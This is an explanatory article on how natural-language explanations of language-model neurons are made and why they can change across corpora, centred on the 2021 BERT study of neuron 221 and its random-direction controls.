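# Language model neuron explanations that change across text domains and languages

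## What is a neuron explanation, and how is it made?

A neuron explanation is a short description, in ordinary words, of what makes one number inside a language model go up. A language model computes many thousands of these numbers as it processes text, and researchers call some of them neurons, by loose analogy with brain cells. Typical explanations are "song titles", "colour words" and "years between 2000 and 2003". People or other language models write these explanations, usually by finding the passages where the neuron's value is highest and naming what those passages have in common.

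The model's weights are fixed once training ends, and they determine how a neuron responds to any given text. But a researcher who draws passages from a different corpus (a collection of texts) may arrive at a different explanation of the same neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, in which neuron 221 of Google's language model BERT looked like a detector of song titles on one corpus and of historical events on another.

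### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The model converts each token to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and revises it through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer as two additions to this vector. An attention block adds information from the vectors of other tokens. A feed-forward block, which many papers call an MLP, then processes each token's vector on its own and adds the result. The vector after a given layer is called the token's hidden state. In GPT models, one more step turns the last hidden state into probabilities for the next token. BERT instead builds representations of a complete text, so its attention blocks draw on tokens to the left and right, while GPT's draw only on what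 came before.

An activation is the value that a neuron takes on a given token or sentence. Which numbers count as neurons is less settled.

### Two things called a neuron

In the BERT study, a neuron is one coordinate of a hidden state. BERT's input format puts a special classification token, CLS, before every sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues used that token's hidden state in the final layer as a summary of the whole sentence. That hidden state is a list of 768 numbers, and each position in the list is a neuron. A neuron's activation for a sentence is the number at its position, which is usually between −1 and 1.

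In the studies of GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI, a neuron is a unit inside a feed-forward block. Leaving out some constants, the block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(xW_{\mathrm{in}})\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where *x* is the token's vector, the two *W*s are matrices of weights, and *g* is a non-linear function that acts on each number separately. Each unit has its own column of input weights. The block multiplies *x* by that column, sums, and passes the total through *g*; the outcome is the neuron's activation. It then sets how strongly the unit's output weights go into the hidden state. The input weights thus work roughly as a pattern detector, and the neuron has one activation per token instead of one per sentence. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers with 6,400 such neurons each, 307,200 in all.

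Researchers define "neuron" differently. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for values that come out of a non-linear function, and call everything else a "unit" or "dimension". *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for any single dimension of any component. The difference matters because there is a real argument that a hidden-state coordinate is the wrong sort of thing to explain.

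If a network has two linear steps, *f(x) = xW₁W₂*, we can rotate the intermediate vector with a matrix *O* and have the next step undo the rotation. The output, *xW₁OO⁻¹W₂*, is the same, but the individual intermediate numbers are different. Nothing about the network made the original coordinates special, so there was no reason to expect any one of them to mean something. If a non-linear function acts on each number separately between the two steps, the rotation no longer cancels. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call the coordinates in this second case a privileged basis. Feed-forward neurons have one by construction, but on their account hidden states do not. They think it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable where the basis is privileged. Even there, the architecture only encourages meaningful features to line up with single neurons,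 and often they don't.

Newer measurements still show the contrast, but it is smaller. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested hidden-state coordinates in 12 models, including four sizes of GPT-2 but not BERT. They paired each coordinate of one model with the best-correlated coordinate of another, measured the correlation on held-out sentences, and then did the same after rotating the coordinates at random. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 for the rotated ones. The gap appeared in every pair of models, but its small size suggests that hidden-state coordinates are only slightly special. The best rotation they could find did far better than the original coordinates.

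Findings about one kind of neuron therefore may not apply to the other. If a BERT coordinate seems to represent three different concepts on three corpora, that may be partly because it is close to an arbitrary direction, which a feed-forward neuron is not. Likewise, a feed-forward neuron that keeps the same explanation on every corpus is poor evidence that BERT coordinates do too. It also matters whether a neuron has one value per sentence or one per token. A sentence-level value can depend on the sentence's topic, length and grammar at once, and the activation alone doesn't show which words caused it.

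### From corpus to explanation

In their survey, Sajjad and colleagues call the standard procedure concept search. A researcher runs a corpus through the model, records the neuron's activation on every sentence or token, sorts the passages by activation, and reads a handful from the top, called the top-activating examples. Whatever they share becomes the explanation. In early work that the survey describes, Kádár and colleagues took the top 20 five-word stretches for each neuron and named the concepts by hand, while Na and colleagues took whole sentences and used a parser to extract candidate words and phrases. Later work automated the reading. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, from 2023, released explanations that GPT-4 wrote for every neuron in GPT-2.

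The procedure sounds mechanical, but whoever runs it makes several decisions, and each can change the answer.

The first step is to choose a corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues used questions from the website Quora, passages from Wikipedia and sentences from novels. For GPT-2, OpenAI sampled the kind of text the model had been trained on. A concept that never occurs in the corpus cannot appear among the top examples, even if the neuron would respond to it strongly. Sajjad and colleagues list this as one of the limits of every method that searches existing text.

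The number of examples also matters. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's version, which took 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and gave GPT-4 the five with the highest activation on any single token, or one excerpt in 12,000. If a neuron responds to two things and one of them activates it slightly more, that one can easily fill all five slots. Bolukbasi and colleagues read ten sentences at a time and counted a pattern when at least three showed it, which is a fairly forgiving rule.

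Explaining a neuron takes more guesswork when its activations are recorded for whole sentences rather than single tokens. Each token-level activation belongs to a particular word, so the explainer looks for what the activating words have in common. With sentence-level activations, the shared property could be any feature of the sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted lexical patterns, such as some variant of the phrase "coat of arms" in each sentence, and structural ones, such as sentences of the same length.

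Most people also read only the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. This is sensible when time is short, since the strongest responses should be the clearest, but it leaves out the moderate activations, which may make up most of what the neuron does on ordinary text. Sampling from every band of activation or adding random passages for contrast gives a fuller picture but requires more reading.

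Finally, a person or model reads the passages and writes the explanation, and the layout of the passages can also affect the result. Lee and colleagues explained GPT-2 neurons using OpenAI's original layout, which puts an activation value after every token, and a simpler one, which shows the plain text and then lists the tokens with high activations. Five of the paper's authors rated the explanations without knowing which layout had produced them. When GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the simpler layout raised the average rating from 3.5 to 4.3 on a five-point scale. With GPT-4, the differences were too small to be significant. Because the neurons were the same in both layouts, a weak explanation can result from how the model writing it handles the layout, though stronger models seem less sensitive to layout.

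### What an explanation claims

A neuron explanation is meant to approximate the function that maps inputs to the neuron's activation. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) define the goal as describing this function in terms a person can understand, including which inputs make the activation high and which do not. It is easy to forget the second group after looking at many top-activating examples.

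Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, turn this into a claim that can be wrong. Let *a* be the neuron, *E* the explanation and *Q* a set of inputs. To assert *E* is to assert that, for every input *q* in *Q*,

*a(q)* > 0 if and only if *q* fits *E*.

In words, the neuron activates on all and only the inputs in *Q* that fit the description. Huang and colleagues use the example "years between 2000 and 2003". A suitable *Q* might contain the strings "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", along with "pizza" and a price. The explanation is too broad if the neuron stays at zero on "2001", and incomplete if the neuron activates on "pizza". They note that English speakers disagree on whether "between" includes the end points, so someone has to fix what *E* means before testing it.

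The set *Q* is part of the claim. Suppose the neuron passes on all six strings, and we then add "1999" and "2004" to the set. If the neuron also activates on those, the explanation is false relative to the larger set, though it was true relative to the smaller one and the model hasn't changed. An explanation without a stated *Q* is therefore incomplete, and the missing *Q* is usually the corpus from which its author took the examples. OpenAI similarly warned that even its high-scoring explanations of GPT-2 neurons describe a correlation and could do very poorly on text unlike the text used to produce them.

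Zero works better as an activation threshold for feed-forward neurons than for BERT's coordinates. A coordinate that ranges from −1 to 1 is not naturally "off" at zero, so a researcher must choose a cut-off to define when it "activates".

An explanation can be partly right, and precision and recall measure how well it fits. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the explanation that activate the neuron. Recall is the share of the inputs activating the neuron that fit the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues give an example from image models that applies equally to sentences. It has six pictures, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron activates on the two dogs and the cat. The explanation "dog" has a precision of 2/2, because both dogs activate the neuron, but a recall of 2/3, because the cat activates it too. "Animal" has a recall of 3/3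 but a precision of 3/6, because all six pictures fit and only three activate the neuron. "Pet" scores 3/3 on both measures, because it fits exactly the three pictures that activate the neuron.

Removing the bear, the monkey and the flamingo raises "animal" to a perfect score, so the scores no longer distinguish it from "pet". Removing only the cat instead gives "dog" a perfect score. A researcher would therefore call this a dog neuron if their corpus had no cats, or a cat neuron if it had no dogs, and either label would fit that corpus.

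Oikarinen and colleagues show that the usual procedure, asking people whether top-activating examples fit an explanation, measures only recall. Those examples all activate the neuron, so the test can't reveal inputs that fit the explanation but don't activate it. An explanation as broad as "animal" can therefore pass easily.

### What can happen on new text

Suppose someone uses encyclopaedia articles to explain a neuron as "names of chemical elements", then runs novels through the model. The neuron may stay inactive, perhaps because novelists seldom mention chemical elements, or it may still activate when a character mentions zinc. Its apparent meaning changes only if it activates strongly on something else, such as terms of endearment.

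A neuron that barely responds to a corpus can seem to have changed its meaning there, because sorting always produces a top ten. If a chemistry neuron's activations are all close to zero in the novels, ten sentences will still rank highest, and if those ten share some property, such as being short lines of dialogue, a reader will find it and write it down. The neuron will then appear to have switched from chemistry to dialogue. Comparing the activations as well as the sentences helps prevent this mistake. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this for BERT and found that the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38 percent of comparisons between two corpora. In the other 62 percent, the ten highest values in one corpus all lay above the ten highest in the other. This doesn't prove that a neuron was inactive in either corpus, since two separate ranges can both be high, but it does mean that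 the top ten sentences from two corpora often reflect responses of different strength.

Many evaluations make the confusion worse by counting an input as active if its activation is in the top few percent for the dataset. Evaluations that recalculate this cut-off for each corpus can never find the neuron inactive, because some inputs are always in the top few percent. Using the first corpus's cut-off for every corpus avoids this.

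With such a cut-off, precision and recall on the new text help distinguish the cases. Precision falls if the novels mention elements but the neuron doesn't activate on them, and recall falls if the neuron activates on endearments. If the novels mention no elements and the neuron never activates, both fractions are zero divided by zero, and the novels provide no evidence about the explanation.

A neuron that really does respond to something else on new text may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An explanation based only on journal articles would probably mention citations, and one based only on fiction would probably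 mention dialogue. Both would be accurate but incomplete.

It is hard to determine how many things a typical neuron responds to. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to break a broad first explanation into separate conditions and group those by meaning. It found averages of about five groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Because the agents grouped descriptions, not activations, the counts depend on how finely the descriptions are grouped and on what the first explanation mentioned. The counts also come from top-activating text in two corpora, one of chatbot conversations and one of web pages, so they would miss any response that neither corpus elicits.

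## What did the 2021 BERT study do and find?

Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked the sentences in each corpus by the value of neuron 221 in BERT's final layer and read the top ten. In a corpus of Quora questions, these were about the meaning of particular songs. In Wikipedia passages, they opened with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters handling objects. A researcher with only one of these corpora could have labelled the neuron "song meanings", "dated events" or "people handling things", and would have found no reason in the ten sentences to doubt the label.

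Each label poorly predicts the neuron's top sentences in the other corpora. If neuron 221 detected songs, its top sentences from a large collection of novels should have included some about people singing or putting on records. If it detected dates, its top Quora questions should have included some that mention a year. The same function from sentences to numbers produced all three rankings, and each label describes that function, at best, on one narrow range of text.

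### Four corpora, ten sentences, two readers

Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT-base uncased, the smaller of the two sizes Google first released, in the version that ignores capitalization. They did not fine-tune it, which would have meant training it further for a particular task, so the final layer's coordinates had not been adapted to a task such as spotting duplicate questions.

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an average of about 156,000 from each of four corpora. These were Quora Question Pairs, a set of questions that people posted on Quora; QNLI, which matches questions with sentences from Wikipedia passages; Wikipedia itself; and the Toronto BookCorpus, a collection of novels. Google had trained BERT on Wikipedia and BookCorpus text, but neuron 221's apparent meaning changed even between those two, so unfamiliar input can't fully explain the change.

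For each sentence *s*, let *h(s)* be the final hidden state of the CLS token. To rank the sentences along some direction *v*, one multiplies each number by a weight and sums:

$$a_v(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} v_i\,h_i(s)$$

If *v* has a 1 in position 221 and zeros elsewhere, the result is neuron 221's activation. If all 768 weights are random, the result is the sentence's value along a random direction, which combines the activations of all the neurons. In both cases, each sentence gets one number, and the annotators see the ten sentences with the highest numbers.

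Each set the annotators read contained either the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random from a corpus. Two people read each set without knowing which kind it was. They did know which corpus it came from, which would have been hard to hide because Quora questions look very different from passages of a novel.

The study included random sentences because its rule for a pattern, three sentences out of ten, can be met by chance. If a fifth of the sentences in a corpus share some property, such as opening with "What is", three or more of ten random sentences will share it 32 percent of the time. If only a tenth have the property, the figure is 7 percent. But the annotators could choose any property they noticed, and with dozens of candidates, the chance that at least one would meet the rule is higher. Nobody can calculate that overall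 chance from first principles, so the study needed to measure it.

### What the annotators found

Annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets, 82 percent of the random-direction sets and 14 percent of the random-sentence sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, so those in the table come from Wilson's method, which suits small samples and assumes the sets are independent. The counts were calculated from the percentages and the number of sets.

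| What picked the ten sentences | Sets | Sets with a pattern | 95% interval | Sets on which annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 61–91% | 2 (8%) |
| A random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 66–91% | 6 (18%) |
| Chance | 29 | 4 (14%) | 5.5–31% | 11 (38%) |

Across the four corpora, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, so Neuron 221, with three labels, is fairly typical. The top sentences for random directions also seemed to express one simple concept on one corpus and a different concept on another.

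The average of 2.5 counts every change of theme equally, even when a neuron responded much more weakly to one corpus than to another.

### What the random directions show

The study found patterns even in the top sentences for random directions. This greatly weakens what had been a natural way to argue that a BERT neuron had learned a concept, which was to show the neuron's top sentences and point to the pattern.

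A pattern was nearly six times as likely in a neuron's top ten sentences as in ten random sentences (0.80 versus 0.14). A clear theme shared by ten sentences is therefore decent evidence that someone selected them by some measure taken from the model. But a pattern was about equally likely for neurons and random directions (0.80 versus 0.82), so the theme gives no reason to think that the measure was a single neuron rather than a random blend of all 768 neurons.

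These results are compatible with BERT's final layer encoding meaning. Ranking sentences along random directions produced interpretable sets far more often than chance, which would be very unlikely if the layer arranged sentences without regard to content. This organisation seems to be a property of the space of sentence vectors as a whole. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of that space and to how narrow common corpora are.

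In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had earlier found no distinction between individual high-level units and random linear combinations of them, according to several methods of analysing units. They too suggested that semantic information lies in the space and not in its individual units. Their result already implied that an interpretable neuron might be no more special than a random combination of neurons. The BERT study also shows that a neuron's interpretation may not hold when the corpus changes from questions to novels.

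The control might give a different result for feed-forward neurons, which have a privileged basis. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) don't count hidden-state coordinates as neurons. On that view, the BERT study compared one set of arbitrary directions with another, so similar results were to be expected.

Feed-forward neurons have done better than random directions in at least one comparison. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) tested how well the 50 best neurons in each early layer of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, could detect particular compound words. The researchers then multiplied the activations by a random matrix, so that every new coordinate blended all the old ones, and repeated the test. In layers 1 to 4, the original neurons matched the compound words better than the blends did. This test differs from reading a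 neuron's top sentences because the researchers chose the concepts in advance and measured how well neurons detected them. Still, the result suggests that the BERT study's finding that neurons were no better than random directions is specific to BERT's final hidden state and may not hold for feed-forward neurons.

### How strong is the evidence?

The samples are small, but even the lower end of the interval for neurons, 61 percent, is about twice the upper end for random sentences.

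The comparison between neurons and random directions is much less precise. The observed gap is about 2 percentage points in favour of random directions, with a 95 percent interval from 23 points in their favour to 18 points in favour of neurons. So the data don't show that the two are equally readable, and a moderate advantage for neurons could easily have gone unnoticed.

In the case most favourable to neurons that the separate intervals allow, 91 percent of neuron sets and 66 percent of random-direction sets would have patterns. A pattern would then be about 1.4 times as likely for a neuron as for a random direction, so finding one would still be weak evidence that a particular neuron is special. The practical lesson is therefore better supported than the claim that the two rates are equal.

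The number of neurons studied is harder to determine. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), treats the 25 neuron sets as 25 different coordinates. But the study's breakdown by corpus gives five, eight, six and six neuron sets, which sum to 25. If annotators had read 25 neurons on all four corpora, there would be 100 sets. If they had read each of 25 neurons on only one corpus, they could not have counted the distinct patterns per neuron across corpora.

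The paper does not make clear how its neurons, corpora and sets fit together. The published numbers could describe eight neurons, some of them missing from one or more corpora, with 20 patterned sets among them, which gives an average of exactly 2.5 patterns per neuron. This is a guess from arithmetic, and the average could equally come from a separate and fuller reading.

The answer affects what the study found. If every neuron was read on all four corpora and 80 percent of those readings showed a pattern, each neuron had an average of 3.2 patterned sets. Since each neuron had only 2.5 distinct patterns on average, about one patterned set in five must have repeated a pattern the same neuron showed on another corpus. Under the eight-neuron arrangement, no pattern repeated. Most readers probably want to know how often an explanation survives a change of corpus, but the study's figures don't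 show whether this happens sometimes or never.

If there were only eight neurons, the interval for neuron sets is probably too narrow, because sets that share a neuron are not independent. Eight neurons would be about 1 percent of the layer, and 25 would be about 3 percent.

Another count in the paper is inconsistent. Two annotators for each of 87 sets should produce 174 annotations, but a table lists 204. The paper doesn't explain the extra 30. Some sets may have had more than two annotators, or some annotators may have recorded more than one pattern. The discrepancy is too small to undermine the large difference between ranked and random sentences, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

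Annotators disagreed on only 2 of the 25 neuron sets but on 11 of the 29 random-sentence sets. Only four random sets (14 percent) were finally counted as having a pattern, so at least seven of the disputed ones were not. If each disagreement means that one annotator saw a pattern and the other didn't, a single annotator saw a pattern in ten random sentences 19 to 33 percent of the time on average, depending on how the disputes were settled. Someone explaining neurons without a second annotator would therefore probably have a false alarm rate above 14 percent.

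A stricter standard for patterns would probably have lowered all three rates. Elhage and colleagues, for example, had some of their paper's authors spend a minute or two on each feed-forward neuron, reading about 20 snippets of text with the activating tokens highlighted. They marked a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. About 35 percent of neurons in ordinary transformers passed.

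That figure doesn't show that BERT's coordinates are twice as interpretable as feed-forward neurons, because the two studies used different models, text, instructions and thresholds. One study required a pattern to cover 80 percent of the strongest activations, and the other required it in three sentences out of ten. One of the three evaluators passed about 20 percent of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40 percent. In discussion afterwards, that evaluator seemed to have been less willing to ignore small activations. Elhage and colleagues studied 660 neurons, far more than the BERT study did, but they didn't compare them with random directions, so their result can't show whether having a pattern distinguishes a feed-forward neuron from a random direction.

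They later became more pessimistic about the whole measure, because further experiments made them doubt that much can be learned about a neuron's weaker responses from its strongest ones. The same doubt applies to the BERT annotations, so an average of 2.5 patterns is weak evidence of how many things a neuron responds to overall.

Finally, the formal results concern one layer of one model. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and thought the results were similar, but they didn't repeat the annotation there. The final CLS vector is also a slightly odd thing to study in a model without fine-tuning. In pre-training, Google used it to judge whether one passage followed another, which doesn't require each coordinate to track a recognisable subject. Token vectors in the middle layers might behave differently, and the informal check can't rule that out.

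### Later readings of the study

Researchers agree on the basic finding but describe it in different ways, and some of the descriptions go beyond the evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues stay close to it, saying that neurons that look interpretable from their top inputs on one dataset seem to do something completely different on another. The word "seem" is appropriate because the top inputs from the second dataset don't show the neuron's behavior any more completely than those from the first.

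The dataset determines which of a neuron's responses a reader sees, and therefore how the reader describes the neuron. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), a survey, mistakenly takes the study to show that the information encoded in neurons itself depends on the idiosyncrasies of datasets.

Shi and colleagues give the random-direction control more weight than the change of corpus. They note the missing confidence intervals and conclude that, in this setting, a convincing description does not distinguish a coordinate of the model from a random direction. They also separate two questions that people discussing the study often conflate: whether a description holds on other corpora, and whether the model uses that direction to produce its output. Tests on other corpora can show that a description is specific to its original corpus. Even when a description passes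 them, answering the second question requires changing the activation and observing the effect.

The survey by Shi and colleagues is mainly about superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features must share neurons. Polysemantic neurons first suggested this idea. The survey lists corpus-dependent descriptions among other possible explanations for some of the evidence. If an arbitrary direction can seem to mean one thing on Quora and another in novels, a neuron with several unrelated descriptions may not be storing several features. It may be a direction that the model never used as a unit, described using several kinds of text. A list of descriptions is therefore poor evidence for superposition, though this doesn't refute the idea and Shi and colleagues don't claim that it does. Testing superposition requires measuring how the model arranges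 its features.

The same kind of control has since raised doubts about newer methods. Many researchers now explain directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of learned directions. In work that Shi and colleagues review, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These came close to fully trained autoencoders on several standard evaluations, including automated scores for how well a description predicts activations. However, tests of whether the directions can control specific behaviour did distinguish the trained autoencoders from the nearly random ones. As with BERT, a method that seemed to find meaningful directions did almost as well on directions that nobody had reason to think were meaningful.

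### Has anyone replicated it?

Bolukbasi and colleagues called for replication, but five years later no one appears to have published a direct one. A direct replication would test the same neurons of another model on several corpora separately, with random directions and random sentences as controls and readers who don't know which items are controls. Several later papers come close to parts of this design, but none carries it out.

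*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion should not affect next-token neurons, which promote one particular token as the model's next word. The authors expect these neurons to behave consistently in any context, unlike the more general neurons in the BERT study. They also drew their examples from the Pile, a training corpus made up of many smaller datasets, and found that the top prompts for each neuron they studied came from at least two of those datasets.

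The argument is plausible, but the check is weak. Both datasets could contain ordinary English prose, and counting the sources of the top prompts doesn't show that the neuron responds to the same thing in each. The label for such a neuron also describes its effect on the output, whereas "song meanings" describes what activates a neuron. A neuron could promote the same token everywhere while activating in different contexts. The authors acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's highest activations came only from specific contexts, such as natural-language text.

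Liu and colleagues had two corpora, one of chatbot conversations and one of web pages, but they pooled the top examples from both before writing any explanations. Pooling gives the explainer a wider range of text, but it also hides the effect that the BERT study found, because if a neuron's top chat examples and top web examples suggested different concepts, they would be mixed together. Ranking the same activations separately for each corpus would have come close to a two-corpus version of the BERT experiment.

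*DUNE* (2026) introduces a method for splitting a neuron into narrower subunits, and it provides the closest parallel to neuron 221 in a more recent language model. It describes three neurons from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model from Google. Neuron 139 responds to web styling code and to conversational prose, neuron 331 to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and neuron 543 to mathematical notation and everyday prose. A researcher with a corpus of conversations and another with a corpus of web pages could write incompatible explanations of neuron 139.

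These three cases are illustrative and don't show how common such neurons are. The study also didn't compare the neurons with random directions, so the cases can't show whether a mixed neuron differs from a random direction. They do give reason for caution about automated checks, because the descriptions of the three whole neurons received automated interpretability scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93, and the highest score went to neuron 543, which responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

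## Why can one neuron look like several concepts?

A neuron that responds to the same two things everywhere can still be labelled differently in each corpus. Suppose a neuron activates on 80 percent of dates, 80 percent of opening brackets and nothing else. If 2 percent of tokens in encyclopaedia text are dates and 0.1 percent are opening brackets, 95 percent of the neuron's activations there are on dates. If 0.05 percent of tokens in code are dates and 5 percent are opening brackets, 99 percent of its activations there are on opening brackets.

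The neuron is the same in both corpora. It activates on 80 percent of dates in each, so the description "dates" has a precision of 80 percent in both. Recall falls from 95 percent to 1 percent because it depends on how common the neuron's other trigger is.

Someone who read ten of the neuron's activating tokens, picked at random from the encyclopaedia, would see three or more brackets only about 1 percent of the time. The BERT study counted three examples as a pattern, so by that standard this reader would almost always miss the brackets. Someone who read the ten top-activating examples instead could miss the dates. If brackets activate the neuron slightly more strongly than dates do, they could fill the whole top ten even in the encyclopaedia, since a million tokens of its text would contain about 800 activating brackets.

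*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes a real neuron with a similar problem. On a test set of academic paper titles and randomly chosen other tokens, the neuron detected paper titles with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95 out of 1. But paper titles made up less than half of all its activations. The rest were section titles, which are so rare among random tokens that they hardly affected the score. A broader label, "titles", covers both triggers, but no such label is available for dates and brackets.

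Changing the mix of text can change a neuron's label only if the neuron responds to more than one thing. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes for what they saw in BERT, none of which requires the neuron to have separate triggers.

### Corpora in separate regions

A sentence's 768 numbers define a point in a 768-dimensional space. Bolukbasi and colleagues' first suggestion is that each corpus occupies its own region of that space. The top sentences from two corpora would then come from different regions, even though the researcher looked in the same direction both times.

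For comparison, the northernmost towns in Chile lie in a desert, and those in Norway lie in the Arctic. Someone who knew only Chile might conclude that "north" means dry, and someone who knew only Norway might conclude that it means cold.

To test the idea, Bolukbasi and colleagues first drew a two-dimensional map of the sentence vectors, in which the sentences clustered by corpus. They then trained a linear classifier, which separates groups of points with flat boundaries, and it identified a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. This shows that some weighted combinations of the 768 numbers separate the corpora well, but not that a typical single neuron does, because the classifier can give most neurons almost no weight.

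The ranges of the top ten activations are more informative about single neurons. The 38 percent overlap rate described earlier is arguably better evidence that the corpora differ than that unrelated sentences can have similar activations, which is the point Bolukbasi and colleagues use it to make. If two equally large corpora had the same distribution of activations on a neuron, their top-ten ranges would fail to overlap only if the ten highest sentences overall all came from one corpus. The chance of that is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.2 percent. Even for the study's most unequal pair, with 58,645 and 203,736 sentences, the ranges should overlap about 92 percent of the time. The observed rate is much lower, so corpora usually differ at the top of a neuron's range.

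Separate regions explain why two corpora give different patterns, but not why ten sentences from one corpus would share a pattern.

### Neighbouring sentences resemble each other

BERT tends to place similar sentences close together in its activation space. If a neuron's top ten sentences happen to be neighbours, they will probably share a subject, whether or not the neuron tracks that subject. A random direction would produce coherent sets of sentences in the same way, which fits the annotation results.

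But top-ranked sentences don't have to be neighbours. They only need a high value on one coordinate and could differ on the other 767. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore devised a locality score, which measures how closely a direction's top sentences resemble true neighbours.

They measured the similarity of two sentences by the dot product of their vectors, which multiplies the vectors number by number and sums the results. For each top sentence, they computed its dot products with its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. They also computed the dot products between pairs of top sentences. Each collection of values gives a histogram, a count of how many values fall in each interval. If the two histograms have counts *aₖ* and *bₖ* in interval *k*, the locality score is

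$$L = \frac{\sum_k \min(a_k, b_k)}{\sum_k \max(a_k, b_k)}$$

Identical histograms score 1 and histograms with no overlap score 0. For example, if the counts are 0, 2 and 8 in one histogram and 5, 3 and 2 in the other, the minimums sum to 4 and the maximums to 16, so the score is 4/16, or 0.25.

The mean score was 0.026 for directions that annotators found meaningful and 0.010 for those they found meaningless. A difference this large would be very unlikely if the groups were alike (p = 0.0004). When each corpus was tested separately, the difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold for Quora (p = 0.009) and novels (p = 0.014), but not for QNLI (p = 0.090) or Wikipedia (p = 0.064).

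Bolukbasi and colleagues' conclusion that the patterns come primarily from local geometry seems too strong. If the two histograms have equal totals, a score of 0.026 means that only about 5 percent of their values match, compared with 2 percent for a score of 0.010. Narrower intervals would lower both scores, so the low scores don't refute the explanation, but they make it hard to argue that top sentences are mostly each other's neighbours.

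The source of the study's "meaningless" Wikipedia score is also unclear. In the published counts, every Wikipedia set that a neuron or random direction had selected contained a pattern, so the score must come from something else, perhaps sets of random sentences or individual annotators' judgements. If it came from random sentences, the comparison would show only that top sentences are closer together than random ones, not that closeness made some top sets look meaningful.

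In a footnote, Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. When top sentences do resemble true neighbours, the test can't show whether the cause is a local cluster or a concept that holds across the whole space. They argue that it can't be such a concept if the direction's meaning changes between corpora. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a concept that follows a direction in only one corpus.

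### A few unusual sentences

A few odd sentences may top the rankings for many neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked this in the Quora data and found it largely true. One question, about what Snoop Dogg means by "lolos" in a Dr. Dre song, was a top sentence for 56 neurons. Another question about songs was a top sentence for 40, and a question about the television series *Skins* for 32.

These three questions were also the farthest, on average, from all other Quora sentences. The most distant 1 percent of sentences accounted for 48 percent of all top activations. The top-ten lists for all 768 neurons had 7,680 places but contained only 4,551 different sentences. Choosing ten sentences at random from the corpus for each neuron would have given about 7,500.

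If questions about songs are among the outliers that top many neurons' rankings, the label "song meanings" may describe Quora's outliers as much as neuron 221. But outliers can't be the whole cause, because Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the illusion persisted when they removed the most distant 1 percent or 10 percent of sentences. They don't report how strongly it persisted, and they ran the check on only one corpus. They also found that the top sentences were generally the same after they rescaled all the vectors to equal length, so these sentences don't rank highly just because their vectors are long.

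### Patterns that readers supply

The third proposed cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. Of the study's six annotators, one recorded 23 patterns in 40 readings, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25. Some of this gap could come from differences in the sets each person read. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report whether everyone had a similar mix.

Annotators may have imagined some of the patterns they reported, but this can explain only a modest part of why one neuron looks like several concepts. Even if every pattern they found in random sentences was imaginary, the same error rate would account for only about one in six of the patterns they found for neurons.

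A more serious error may be choosing the wrong pattern from several real ones. The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most were about songs, but they also asked for a meaning and contained nested quotation marks. The Wikipedia sentences described past events, but they also opened with "On" and a date. Bolukbasi and colleagues weren't sure whether to describe the subject or the sentence structure. The top sentences from all the corpora may even share some property that nobody named, in which case the neuron would be more consistent than its labels.

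### Do any directions keep their meaning?

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept to describe what might be happening in BERT. A global concept has a direction that leads to more sentences containing the concept from any starting point. A dataset-level concept also has a direction, but it only works within the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction that leads to more of them.

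In the geographical comparison, day length in June is a global concept, because days get longer farther north in both Chile and Norway. Dryness is a dataset-level concept, because the land gets drier farther north in Chile but not in Norway. Vineyards are a local concept, because they cluster in certain valleys and don't keep increasing in any compass direction.

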